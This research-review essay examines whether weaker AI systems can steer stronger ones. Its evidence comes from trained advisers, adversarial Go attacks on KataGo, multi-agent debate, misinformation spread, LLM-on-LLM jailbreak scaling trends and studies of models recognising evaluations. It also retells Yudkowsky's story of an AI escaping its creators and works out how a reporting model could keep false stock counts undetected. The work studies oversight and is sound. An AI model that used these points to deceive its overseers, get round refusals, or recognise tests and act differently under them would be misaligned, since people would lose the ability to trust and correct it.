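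The task was to translate from Kalamang, a language with very little written material to train on. The adviser improved GPT-4o mini's score by 12.7 points but GPT-5's by only 1.6. Asawa and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 could fill most of the knowledge gap by itself, and its score was already close to the human expert's 51.6. But the adviser had learned to write for GPT-4o mini, so some of the benefit may have been lost when it advised GPT-5 instead. Training an adviser directly with GPT-5 would help separate these explanations.

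A trained adviser did not significantly improve even GPT-4o mini's performance on MATH-500, a set of mathematical problems. GPT-4o mini was already good at these problems, and the adviser's advice apparently added nothing useful. An adviser that works by supplying knowledge will presumably help less as the models it advises learn more.

The coding results are better evidence that an adviser can help with work it might not be able to do itself. The target tried to fix faults in a Python library and received new advice after every five steps. A failed fix scored 0, and a successful one scored between 0.5 and 1, with fewer steps scoring higher. A fix that took 20 of the permitted 40 steps scored 0.75.

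Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to be efficient made no detectable difference. An untrained adviser cut its average from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of faults it fixed fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. With the trained adviser it took 14.4 steps and still fixed 61.2%. Gemini 3 Pro saved 5.4 steps, or about 17%, with no loss of success. (The paper's abstract gives 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, which matches the saving for Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

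For one fault, the untrained adviser wrote a four-part plan and an example of a fix. After training, it told the target to begin by searching the code for a particular word. The adviser had to predict that the target would do well once it was looking at the right part of the code, but it did not have to be able to repair the fault itself.

Other researchers have built similar pairs. *Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small controller to break tasks down for a larger model. In *ExecTune*, a small guide writes a strategy for a larger model, and the results depend on how likely the larger model is to follow it faithfully. One guide had 1.7 billion weights and worked with versions of Claude Haiku on mathematics and code.

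### Aims that the target could not guess

A target model doing taxes is already trying to get the right answer, so an adviser that helps it is not giving it a new aim. The review experiments are closer to steering. GPT-4o mini could not work out that Matei wants a ten-word review, however intelligent it was, because the trainer chose that number and left it out of the prompt.

If L is the length of the review and P the length the user prefers, the reward is

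1 / (1 + |L − P|/P).

A user who wants a 1,000-word review and gets 500 words gives a reward of about 0.67, while Matei would give the same review 0.02. The trained adviser averaged 0.94 across five users. In a related test, where users preferred different reading levels, a judging model classified 99.6% of the reviews as matching the user's preference.

The adviser's original instructions said to think carefully about length, which revealed much of the solution. Without this hint, its average reward was 0.749 after five passes through the training data, compared with 0.941 with the hint. After 20 passes, it reached 0.941 too. A trainer who doesn't know which feature of the advice matters can leave the adviser to find it, though this takes more attempts.

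These advisers also worked with stronger targets. Asawa and colleagues report that the advisers matched GPT-5's output to users' preferences at rates of 85–100%, compared with 40–60% for methods that search for a single fixed prompt. On review length, an adviser trained with GPT-4o mini raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average reward from 0.433 to 0.836. In translation, by contrast, GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge the adviser could offer. A stronger target may be no better at guessing a private preference, so an adviser with that information can stay useful across a wide capability gap.

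Writing different advice for each case helped too. With 100 users, GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 alone and 0.63 with a prompt that listed everyone's preferences. It scored 0.85 with the trained adviser, which had to learn those preferences from scores. Having the preferences in its context was apparently not enough for GPT-4o mini to use them well.

### A poor Go player that beats a superhuman program

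It is hard to say exactly how much weaker these advisers are than their targets, because they do different jobs. Strength is easier to compare in the board game Go, where both sides play the same game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacking programs played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They started with random weights and faced stronger versions of KataGo as they improved. An attacker planned its moves by using KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker had no access to KataGo's weights, and in a game it could only place stones or pass.

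Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a fixed rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second attacker against the version with the rule, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the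 capture.

Both attackers beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues were looking for this pattern, because a program that beat everyone might simply be better at Go. No single ranking of Go ability can describe these results, because if the attacker ranks above KataGo and KataGo ranks above the amateurs, the attacker should beat the amateurs too. The attacker had a narrow skill at making one opponent blunder, and it gained nothing from examining more than 600 positions per move.

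Examining more positions helped KataGo, but not much. The second attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo examined a million positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million. Examining ten million positions takes more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The attacker's results got steadily worse, and it won none of 50 games against a KataGo network released in May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, increasing the total computing power used to train it by about half. It still used a version of the ring trick, and it won 47% of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000.

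KataGo's extra training protected it against the attacker it was trained to beat, but much less well against one that kept learning. The training did increase the resources the attacker needed to win, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more of it could make KataGo impractical to exploit.

### Conditions that made the steering possible

The advisers and the Go attackers all had narrow aims. A Go attacker only needs KataGo to make one disastrous mistake, however well it plays otherwise. An adviser trained on review length didn't change GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MATH-500. If someone trained the reporting model to win orders for Brook, it might become very good at that without learning to influence the firm's other decisions.

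They also got feedback after every attempt. The reporting model or its trainer would need to find out which supplier the firm chose. The reporting model would not need to know why the ordering model chose it, because GRPO uses only the score.

The number of attempts is a serious obstacle outside the laboratory. At one order a day, 32,000 attempts would take almost 88 years. A trainer would have to practise on a copy of the ordering model or on a cheaper substitute, and evidence is mixed on how well such practice carries over. Advisers kept much of their effect when Asawa and colleagues moved them to models from other companies. But the second Go attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

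But one of Wang's colleagues, a Go expert, learned the ring trick by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero. Several programs shared the weakness, even though the attacker had learned to exploit it mainly in KataGo. Advice in plain language may transfer well because any competent model can use it. I expect an adviser that relied on a quirk of the model it practiced on to transfer less well.

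Finally, the targets did not learn while the weaker systems were practising on them. After KataGo's later training, the attacker went from winning almost every game to winning none. A firm that retrained its ordering model on examples of slanted reports could similarly reduce a reporting model's influence over it. Making the ordering model generally more capable might not be enough, because KataGo had become superhuman without losing the weakness the attacker exploited.

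### Targets with no reason to resist

The main objection to the adviser experiments is that the targets had no reason to resist, so the experiments show steering but not control. A model trying to calculate someone's tax should use a good hint. In the review experiments, the prompt included an instruction to follow the adviser's guidance, so the high scores partly measure how well the target follows instructions.

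Asawa and colleagues also tried letting the target decide when to request advice, but leading models rarely did so. The adviser's influence therefore depended on software that put its advice into the target's context whether or not the target had requested it. In another test, an adviser trained on review length did not make a stronger target worse at mathematics, translation or code. The target seems to have ignored the irrelevant advice, though a misleading hint about the task would be harder to ignore.

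The Go results answer part of the objection. KataGo was trained to win, so its aim was directly opposed to the attacker's, and it still lost. The prosecutor in the previous section gets his way by choosing what a perfect reasoner learns, but the Go attacker had no private information, because both players could see the whole board. It beat a target that had all the relevant information but judged one kind of position badly. By Shepherd's measure, the attacker had a high degree of control over the result against the KataGo networks it had trained against, and very little against Leela Zero.

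But KataGo had no way to detect that an opponent was exploiting it. Its search predicts the opponent's moves as if the opponent played like KataGo. It keeps no memory of earlier games, and it can't refuse to play or ask anyone about an opponent's strange moves. An ordering model might detect that its reports always favour Brook and alert the firm. The Go results therefore show that opposed aims are not enough to protect a stronger system, but they are little evidence about a target that can work out what the weaker system is doing.

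It is also unclear whether language models are easier or harder to exploit than KataGo. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far stronger than any human and had trained entirely against an opponent that was trying to win. But they also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A closer test for language models would be to train a small adviser to steer a larger model towards an outcome the larger model has been told to avoid, and to warn the larger model that the advice may be slanted. Experiments with models that were not trained to persuade are only a partial test, because those models have not had thousands of attempts to learn what works.

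## How far weaker models sway stronger ones in conversation

Weaker language models can lead a stronger one to abandon a correct answer when they discuss a question together. Unlike trained advisers and Go attackers, which practise on their targets thousands of times, these models have had no such practice, and the weaker ones usually aim only to get the answer right. Researchers often call these discussions debates, but they differ from the debates used for oversight, in which two models argue before a separate judge.

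### One strong model and two weak ones

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had three models of very unequal ability discuss questions from three tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects; CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge; and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. Working alone on MMLU, GPT-4o mini scored 82.6%, Llama 3.1 8B 55.6% and Mistral 7B 34.0%.

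Each group had three members, which first answered alone and gave their reasons. In each of two further rounds, every member saw the others' answers and reasons and answered again. Wynn and colleagues compared the group's majority vote before and after the discussion, using 100 questions from each set and five random seeds.

| Group | CommonsenseQA, before → after | MMLU, before → after | GSM8K, before → after |
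|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o mini, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

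The group with one copy of GPT-4o mini and two of Mistral lost 7 points on MMLU after discussion. The standard errors of its two scores are 2.9 and 1.2 points, so the loss is probably real, but many of the smaller changes that Wynn and colleagues report could be chance. The group with one copy of GPT-4o mini and two of Llama improved after discussion on both MMLU and GSM8K, as did the group with one copy of each model. All ten groups did worse on CommonsenseQA. GPT-4o mini alone scored higher than every group in which weaker models outnumbered it, whether or not the group held a discussion.

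The 7-point loss does not prove that the copies of Mistral changed GPT-4o mini's answers. Each copy is right on about 34% of GSM8K questions, so the two can give a correct answer from GPT-4o mini a second vote on at most about 68% of them. The group scored 90.2% before any discussion, so ties must often have gone to GPT-4o mini. Suppose GPT-4o mini correctly answers A, one copy of Mistral answers B and the other answers C. If the second copy switches to B during the discussion, B wins the vote and the group gets the question wrong, even though GPT-4o mini has not changed its answer. Weak models can also make each other worse, since three copies of Mistral with no stronger model lost 9.2 points on MMLU.

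Wynn and colleagues also followed individual answers from round to round, which gives better evidence. Across all the models, more answers changed from correct to wrong than the reverse. A model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when neither of the other two agreed with it, and models that held out in the first round were more likely to give way in the second. But the strongest model wasn't the easiest to sway. On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini and Mistral abandoned correct answers far less often than Llama.

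### Conformity and misplaced trust

One explanation is conformity. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to agree with whoever it is talking to. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter it by telling the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce how often the models dropped correct answers, and in many cases they dropped them more often.

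Going along with the majority can also be reasonable when a model has no information about how reliable the others are. Suppose that GPT-4o mini chooses A on a question with four options and both copies of Mistral choose B. Assume that the three models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. By Bayes' rule, A has a probability of about 76% given each model's true accuracy on MMLU, so GPT-4o mini should keep its answer. But if it assumed that the others were as accurate as itself, the probability of A would be less than 7%, and it should switch to B.

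The discussion prompt didn't indicate which assumption was right. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the agreement between the two Mistral copies is probably even weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

Not knowing which member is most reliable doesn't fully explain why teams of models fall short of their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four models, drawn from a range that ran up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They measured each team's shortfall as a percentage of its best member's score, so a team that scores 60% when its best member scores 80% has a shortfall of 25%. The shortfall ranged from 6.3% to 41.1% across five benchmarks, and teams still fell short when the prompt named the member with the most expertise on the question.

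Pappu and colleagues used ranking tasks from research on human teams to separate failing to identify the expert from identifying the expert but not following their view. The second failure caused most of the loss in performance. The models tended to settle on a position between the expert's view and everyone else's. Teams that compromised more did worse, as did larger teams. According to older studies that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams usually reach the expert's level once they know who the expert is.

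The habit of compromise did make teams more resistant to sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one member to sabotage the team, the results hardly changed. A weak model with a different aim may have little effect on a group that averages its members' views. The ordering model in the warehouse has no other members' views to average with a slanted report.

### Discussions with something to check

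Discussion works much better when each model can test what the others claim. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave groups of models logic puzzles about knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either). The models had to infer each character's role from the characters' statements. The models discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion.

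The groups' accuracy rose from 17% before discussion to 69% after it on puzzles with four characters, and from 3% to 36% on puzzles with eight. A separate model could break ties in a group's final answer, but tie-breaking can't explain most of the gain, because individual members' accuracy also rose, from 35% to 77% on the four-character puzzles.

Stronger models were much better at correcting a mistake they shared with the majority. After starting a round in a majority with the wrong answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended it with the right one 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its teams. Even the best model stayed wrong about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues found that these corrections were rare but contributed more to the final score than any other change of answer. The figures cover only models that started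 out wrong, so they do not directly measure how often a strong model with the right answer gives in to weaker ones.

Letting the models see each other's stated confidence made no significant difference. This is slight evidence against the idea that models only need some sign of who is reliable, though stated confidence may be a poor sign.

Discussions seem to go worse when the participants exchange little except verdicts. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models the reference answer to a question and had them judge whether another model's answer was correct. Groups of three judges gave verdicts, criticised each other's and revised their own for up to five rounds. No group beat its strongest member. The best group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone. The best group of different models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its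 strongest member.

Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the other judges too little to examine, so a confident wrong verdict can spread to a judge that was right. This would also fit the results from Wynn and colleagues, in which six of the ten groups gained from discussion on the math problems in GSM8K and none did on CommonsenseQA. A model can recheck the steps of a mathematical solution, but it has little to recheck when another model asserts that one everyday phrase answers a question better than another.

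### One participant with false information

A weak model differs from a strong one in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference causes the harm. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) isolated one possible cause, false information, by using three copies of the same model and giving some of them a misleading passage. No copy was instructed to deceive. The researchers compared discussion among the copies with a vote among three copies that answered independently, where the same number had read the passage.

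When one copy was misinformed, discussion was never significantly better than voting. On questions of moral judgment, it was worse for all three models tested, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Two copies that have not read the passage can outvote the one that has, but in a discussion the misinformed copy sometimes persuades one of them.

When two or all three copies had read the passage, two of the models instead did better with discussion on all three question sets, by up to 24 points when the copies voted at the end. So discussion can repair errors as well as spread them, depending partly on how many participants start with bad information.

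The misinformed copy had more influence because it disagreed with the others more often, not because it was more persuasive. When copies disagreed, the others adopted its answer no more often than they adopted an uninformed copy's answer. Speaking last also increased its influence. Other copies adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

True information spread too. On common-sense questions, giving one copy a true passage helped the group 48–81% as much as giving it to all three, while giving one copy a false passage hurt the group only 25–28% as much as giving it to all three. This difference was smaller on factual questions and disappeared for one of the models.

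Becker and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three copies had read a false passage, the warning recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting, and it did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true. A firm could add such a sentence to its ordering model's instructions at almost no cost. Having another model list unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, perhaps because the copies had already stated their answers.

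### From more errors to a chosen error

When a group's accuracy on MMLU falls from 65.8% to 58.8%, weaker models have influenced the outcome but have not steered it, because nobody chose which wrong answers the group would give. If someone had wanted one particular wrong answer to each question, seven extra errors per 100 questions, spread evenly over the three wrong options, would have produced that answer only two or three more times.

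The passages that Becker and colleagues used come closer to steering, because each supports a particular wrong answer. A language model wrote them under instructions to mislead. Passages by Llama 3.3, the oldest of the three models in the study, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 12 points on factual questions, 24 on common-sense questions and 32 on moral judgment. Each question in the last two sets has only two possible answers, so nearly every extra error there should be the answer the passage argued for.

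If age is a fair guide to capability here, a weaker model steered a stronger one with a single passage. But the stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote more damaging passages. It lost 26, 50 and 41 points on the same three sets when it read its own passages.

The models had little reason to doubt these passages. The prompt presented each passage as extra information, and only the model's own knowledge could contradict it. A model that orders stock has no such knowledge to contradict a false stock count.

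### Success and the capability gap

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and testers check this training by trying to get the models to answer anyway. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as the testers. This is a better test of control than a discussion about exam questions, because the persuading model pursues a chosen outcome that the target was trained to resist.

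They ran more than 600 pairs of models, with 29 different targets, on 50 requests that the targets were supposed to refuse. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and converted each score p to its logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a correct answer, so the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% about 1, and 88% about 2. The scale stretches differences near the top, so going from 88% to 95% raises the logit by about as much as going from 50% to 73%.

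The capability gap is the persuading model's logit minus the target's, so it is negative when the persuading model is weaker. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues converted the success rates to logits as well and fitted a straight line to them. The median line is

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

If the two models are equally capable, the gap is 0 and the logit of success is −0.79, which corresponds to a success rate of 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps.

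| Capability gap | Target's MMLU-Pro score if the persuading model scores 50% | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 12% | 94% |
| +1 | 27% | 72% |
| 0 | 50% | 31% |
| −1 | 73% | 7% |
| −2 | 88% | 1% |

The odds of success fall by a factor of about 5.6 with each step down the table. A model one unit weaker than its target is far from controlling it. A low success rate can still matter, because at 7%, 50 requests would produce three or four answers that the developer wanted the target to refuse.

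More capable models were better at persuading other models and at resisting persuasion. A model's average success across all targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Scores on the social-science parts of the test predicted success better than scores on the science and engineering parts. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuading a model draws on psychological insight, but note that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

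The curve for one family of open-weights models, Qwen2.5, also closely matched the results for Gemini and OpenAI reasoning models, which had not been used to fit it and which all scored higher than any of the persuading models. This makes it less likely that the decline is peculiar to the small targets that make up much of the data.

### What the curve leaves out

A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of only about 1.5% would produce a 31% success rate over 25 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since the persuading model sees how the target responded to earlier ones. Still, success rates would presumably be much lower than the curve predicts if the target could remember failed attempts, or if a firm blocked a source after several of them.

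The estimates for very weak persuaders are also rough. With 50 requests, the lowest nonzero success rate an experiment can record is 2%. For gaps beyond −3.5, the median line predicts a success rate of about 0.1%, while Panfilov and colleagues report only that success rates did not exceed 20%.

MMLU-Pro is a crude proxy for either persuasion or resistance, and it will become cruder as models approach full marks. A rise from 98% to 99% changes the logit by 0.7, as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty test questions at that level could shift the predicted success rate substantially. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human testers will become less effective as models surpass them, but the forecast depends on MMLU-Pro scores remaining informative near the top of their range.

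Four of the 29 targets, all early Llama models, didn't fit the curve. They resisted much stronger persuaders than their scores would predict, probably because of their safety training. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing even harmless requests, and the fourth model, Llama 3 8B, seems to have been trained on attempts to get round its refusals. Later Llama models followed the general trend. A model can evidently learn to resist without becoming more capable, as KataGo partly did.

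None of the persuading models had trained for persuasion by trial and error. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that such training could make a weak model far more effective than its test score suggests, but add that models trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. The Go attackers had the same strengths and limits. The curve is therefore best read as an estimate of how well a general-purpose model can persuade without such training.

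This result is also specific to refusals, which developers work hard to protect. Nobody has trained the ordering model to resist buying from Brook, and buying from Brook is often sensible. A model that almost never gives in to a weaker one over a forbidden request might still accept the weaker model's account of the week's deliveries without question.

### Are stronger models harder to sway?

Some other evidence is consistent with the curve. In 2026, Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported on a study by Lennart Meincke and colleagues that tested whether familiar techniques for persuading people make models more likely to comply with requests they should refuse. In 126,000 conversations with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effect was much weaker than in the same researchers' 2025 study of older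 models.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of capability, because newer models have usually had different safety training as well. The experiment also tested techniques that people use on each other and did not use weaker models as persuaders. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on models as legal decision tools, cites earlier work that found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade.

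*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested six models over several rounds of persuasion and found that susceptibility varied unevenly with model size and subject. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, changed its beliefs quickly, with 82.5% of the changes coming after the first persuasive message. GPT-4o mini was the most resistant. Asking the models to state their confidence made them easier to persuade.

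*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) goes against the trend. It tested how models rank documents when one contains text meant to take over the ranking. In two model families, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, larger models tended to fall for this more often, although the pattern was uneven and sometimes reversed in Qwen3. Larger models may be more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions, including ones they should ignore.

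More reasoning does not always protect a model either. Laddha and colleagues gave their judges extra instructions on how to judge. Telling them to be lenient lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10.2 points and that of the larger Qwen3-14B by about 0.1, which fits the usual trend. But telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points when it had to answer almost immediately and by 11.9 points when it could reason at length. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives a misleading instruction more chances to take effect.

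In experiments by Becker and colleagues, false passages reduced the accuracy of both older and newer models. Llama 3.3 lost less accuracy than the two newer models in eight of nine comparisons, each using one model's passages on one set of questions. The newer models may have relied more heavily on the text they were given, which is useful when the text is true.

These results are easier to reconcile if resistance consists of several abilities that only partly improve together. A more capable model can more often find the flaw in a bad argument, but it may also follow a planted instruction more faithfully, and it still can't deduce a fact it has no way to check. Training can improve some of these abilities, but more in some models than in others. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, training on examples of persuasion brought GPT-4o mini's resistance to 98.6% and raised Mistral 7B's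 from 35.7% to 79.3%. The Llama models stayed below 14% even after training on their own failures.

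## Whether the stronger system can tell that it is being misled

A stronger system that cannot check a false report directly may still notice that the report conflicts with other things it knows. To control a better reasoner through false inputs, a weaker system has to keep them consistent with each other and with what the stronger system already knows, well enough that the stronger system doesn't detect the deception. The difficulty of doing this is the main reason to doubt that such control can last.

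An honest reporting model's figures are automatically consistent because they all come from one real warehouse. Suppose the warehouse holds 400 cartons and a dishonest reporting model reports 40. If it keeps subtracting 360 from the true count, the reported stock will still rise with each delivery and fall with each sale. The lie is easy to keep up unless the firm sells 50 cartons before the next delivery arrives. Stock can't fall from 40 to −10, so the reporting model must then understate the sales, which may not match the firm's takings, or invent a delivery, which the supplier could deny.

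### A message from slower minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, dramatised this problem in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one every second, and the changes form a binary message. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived.

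Physicists work out that the bits form a picture of a universe with different physics. A second picture arrives ten years later and lets them test their theories. After thousands of years, the humans can see that the senders are trying to teach them the word for "rock". They conclude that the senders are not very bright, and are fairly sure that their own universe is a simulation on the senders' computer. The humans pretend to be stupid, persuade the senders to connect them to the internet, and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. All of this takes the humans half a billion years, during which only three days pass for the senders.

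The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the senders for the people who built it. The senders control everything the humans see but lose control anyway. This outcome depends on the humans having ample data, ample time to think about it, and a way to act on the senders' world. The senders also never suspect anything, so they never restart the simulation.

An ordering model has the channel, since it places orders and can e-mail suppliers, but it has much less information and time. A daily report is far shorter than the senders' pictures, and the model may have only minutes to think before ordering. If the firm clears its context every night, the model can't compare today's report with last month's. But it learned a great deal about real businesses in training, while the humans in the story started out knowing nothing about the senders.

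The senders are also sincere. Their pictures show their own world, so the humans can learn about it by studying the pictures. A false stock count, by contrast, may have no connection to the number of cartons in the warehouse.

### How much a little data can reveal

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of video of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. A summary in the later forum post *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* claims only that a huge team of experts could deduce something like Galileo's account of gravity from one or two frames.

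Readers disputed how much a reasoner could infer from so little data. One asked for a test in which an approximation of an ideal reasoner would be given three frames to see what it inferred. Another pointed out that the humans in the story had grown up in a data-rich world, which gave them the minds and the mathematics to interpret the message. A third doubted that anyone could infer human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because the video would look the same whatever the psychology of the people who filmed it. Someone who knew more about the senders' biology might still be unable to tell which of many kinds of mind they had, and each kind would need a different approach to manipulate.

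Yudkowsky accepts two limits that partly support these replies. One more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. The first limit still leaves a better reasoner with a large advantage. If a strong reasoner eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation and a weaker one eliminates a quarter, the strong reasoner needs about 30 observations to get from a billion hypotheses to one, while the weaker one needs about 72.

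The second limit is that the ordering model can't work out the real stock count from an invented one. It may still discover that the reports are unreliable, which could be enough to end the reporting model's control, because the ordering model can then stop acting on the reports.

### Evidence that the reports are invented

Suppose the ordering model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that its reports are invented. It then finds a series of inconsistencies, each three times as likely if the reports are invented as if they are honest. If the inconsistencies are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 3, so after n of them

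odds = 3ⁿ / 99.

| Inconsistencies | Odds that the reports are invented | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

The odds are roughly even after four inconsistencies and above 7 to 1 after six. But if one faulty scanner caused all six, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability is only about 3%.

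The ordering model should also count the figures that check out. Suppose a check finds an inconsistency 30% of the time if the reports are invented and 10% of the time if they are honest. An inconsistency still multiplies the odds that the reports are invented by 3, but a figure that checks out multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the reports are invented, the model will typically need about 30 checks, 9 that find an inconsistency and 21 that do not, to reach even odds.

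Small differences in skill greatly change the number of checks needed. If a more capable ordering model finds an inconsistency in 60% of its checks on invented reports, and still in 10% of its checks on honest ones, it needs about six checks to tell them apart. If the reporting model is careful enough to lower the 60% to 15%, the ordering model needs about 375, or more than a year of daily checks. A weaker system that tells few, small lies may therefore go undetected for a long time, even by a much better reasoner.

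All of this assumes that the ordering model knows how often honest reports contain inconsistencies, which it may not if it has never seen an honest report. Suppose it thinks that 30% of checks on invented reports find an inconsistency, and that the rate for honest reports is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. If it keeps finding inconsistencies in 30% of its checks, it can eventually rule out a careful, honest reporting model, but not a careless, honest one, which would produce the same rate. The odds that the reports are invented rise from 1:99 to about 2:99 and then stop rising, however many reports it reads.

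A more intelligent ordering model with the same information would also stop at 2%. To get further, it needs something from outside the reports, such as an email from Arden, a look through the warehouse camera, or a reliable idea of what honest reports look like. Training can supply some knowledge of what honest reports look like, because language models learn from vast amounts of text by real people.

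### Do models recognise artificial conversations?

Developers often test models in made-up situations, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Researchers have therefore measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The results give some idea of how well a capable model can detect a made-up situation, although the warehouse lie is probably harder to detect because most of the report around it is true.

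*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about whether the transcript came from a test. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could work badly for another. A transcript's score was the share of answers that called it a test.

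The reported measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. The four open-weights models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

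An AUROC of 0.89 is less impressive when tests are rare. If scores for tests and real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a model with this AUROC could flag about 81% of tests while wrongly flagging 19% of real conversations. A flag then multiplies the odds that a conversation is a test by about 4. If only one conversation in 100 is a test, a flagged conversation has only about a 4% chance of being one. A model would need several independent signs, as in the warehouse, before it had good reason to treat a conversation as a test.

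The scores may also partly reflect which model produced the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts from each of the six, and the model that produced a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. It should have explained none, because all the transcripts came from real use.

It is less clear whether recognition improves steadily with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a power law across four model families, meaning that each tenfold increase in size multiplies the measure of recognition by the same factor. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) warns that apparent recognition could reflect familiarity with the tests from training data. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covered 37 open-weights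 models and found that training to follow instructions mattered more than size.

### A weaker model that simulates the world for a stronger one

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has run an experiment closer to the warehouse example. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the users and write the results of every tool that a target model used. One target was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, generally the stronger model. The target was supposed to believe that it was helping with research inside an AI company.

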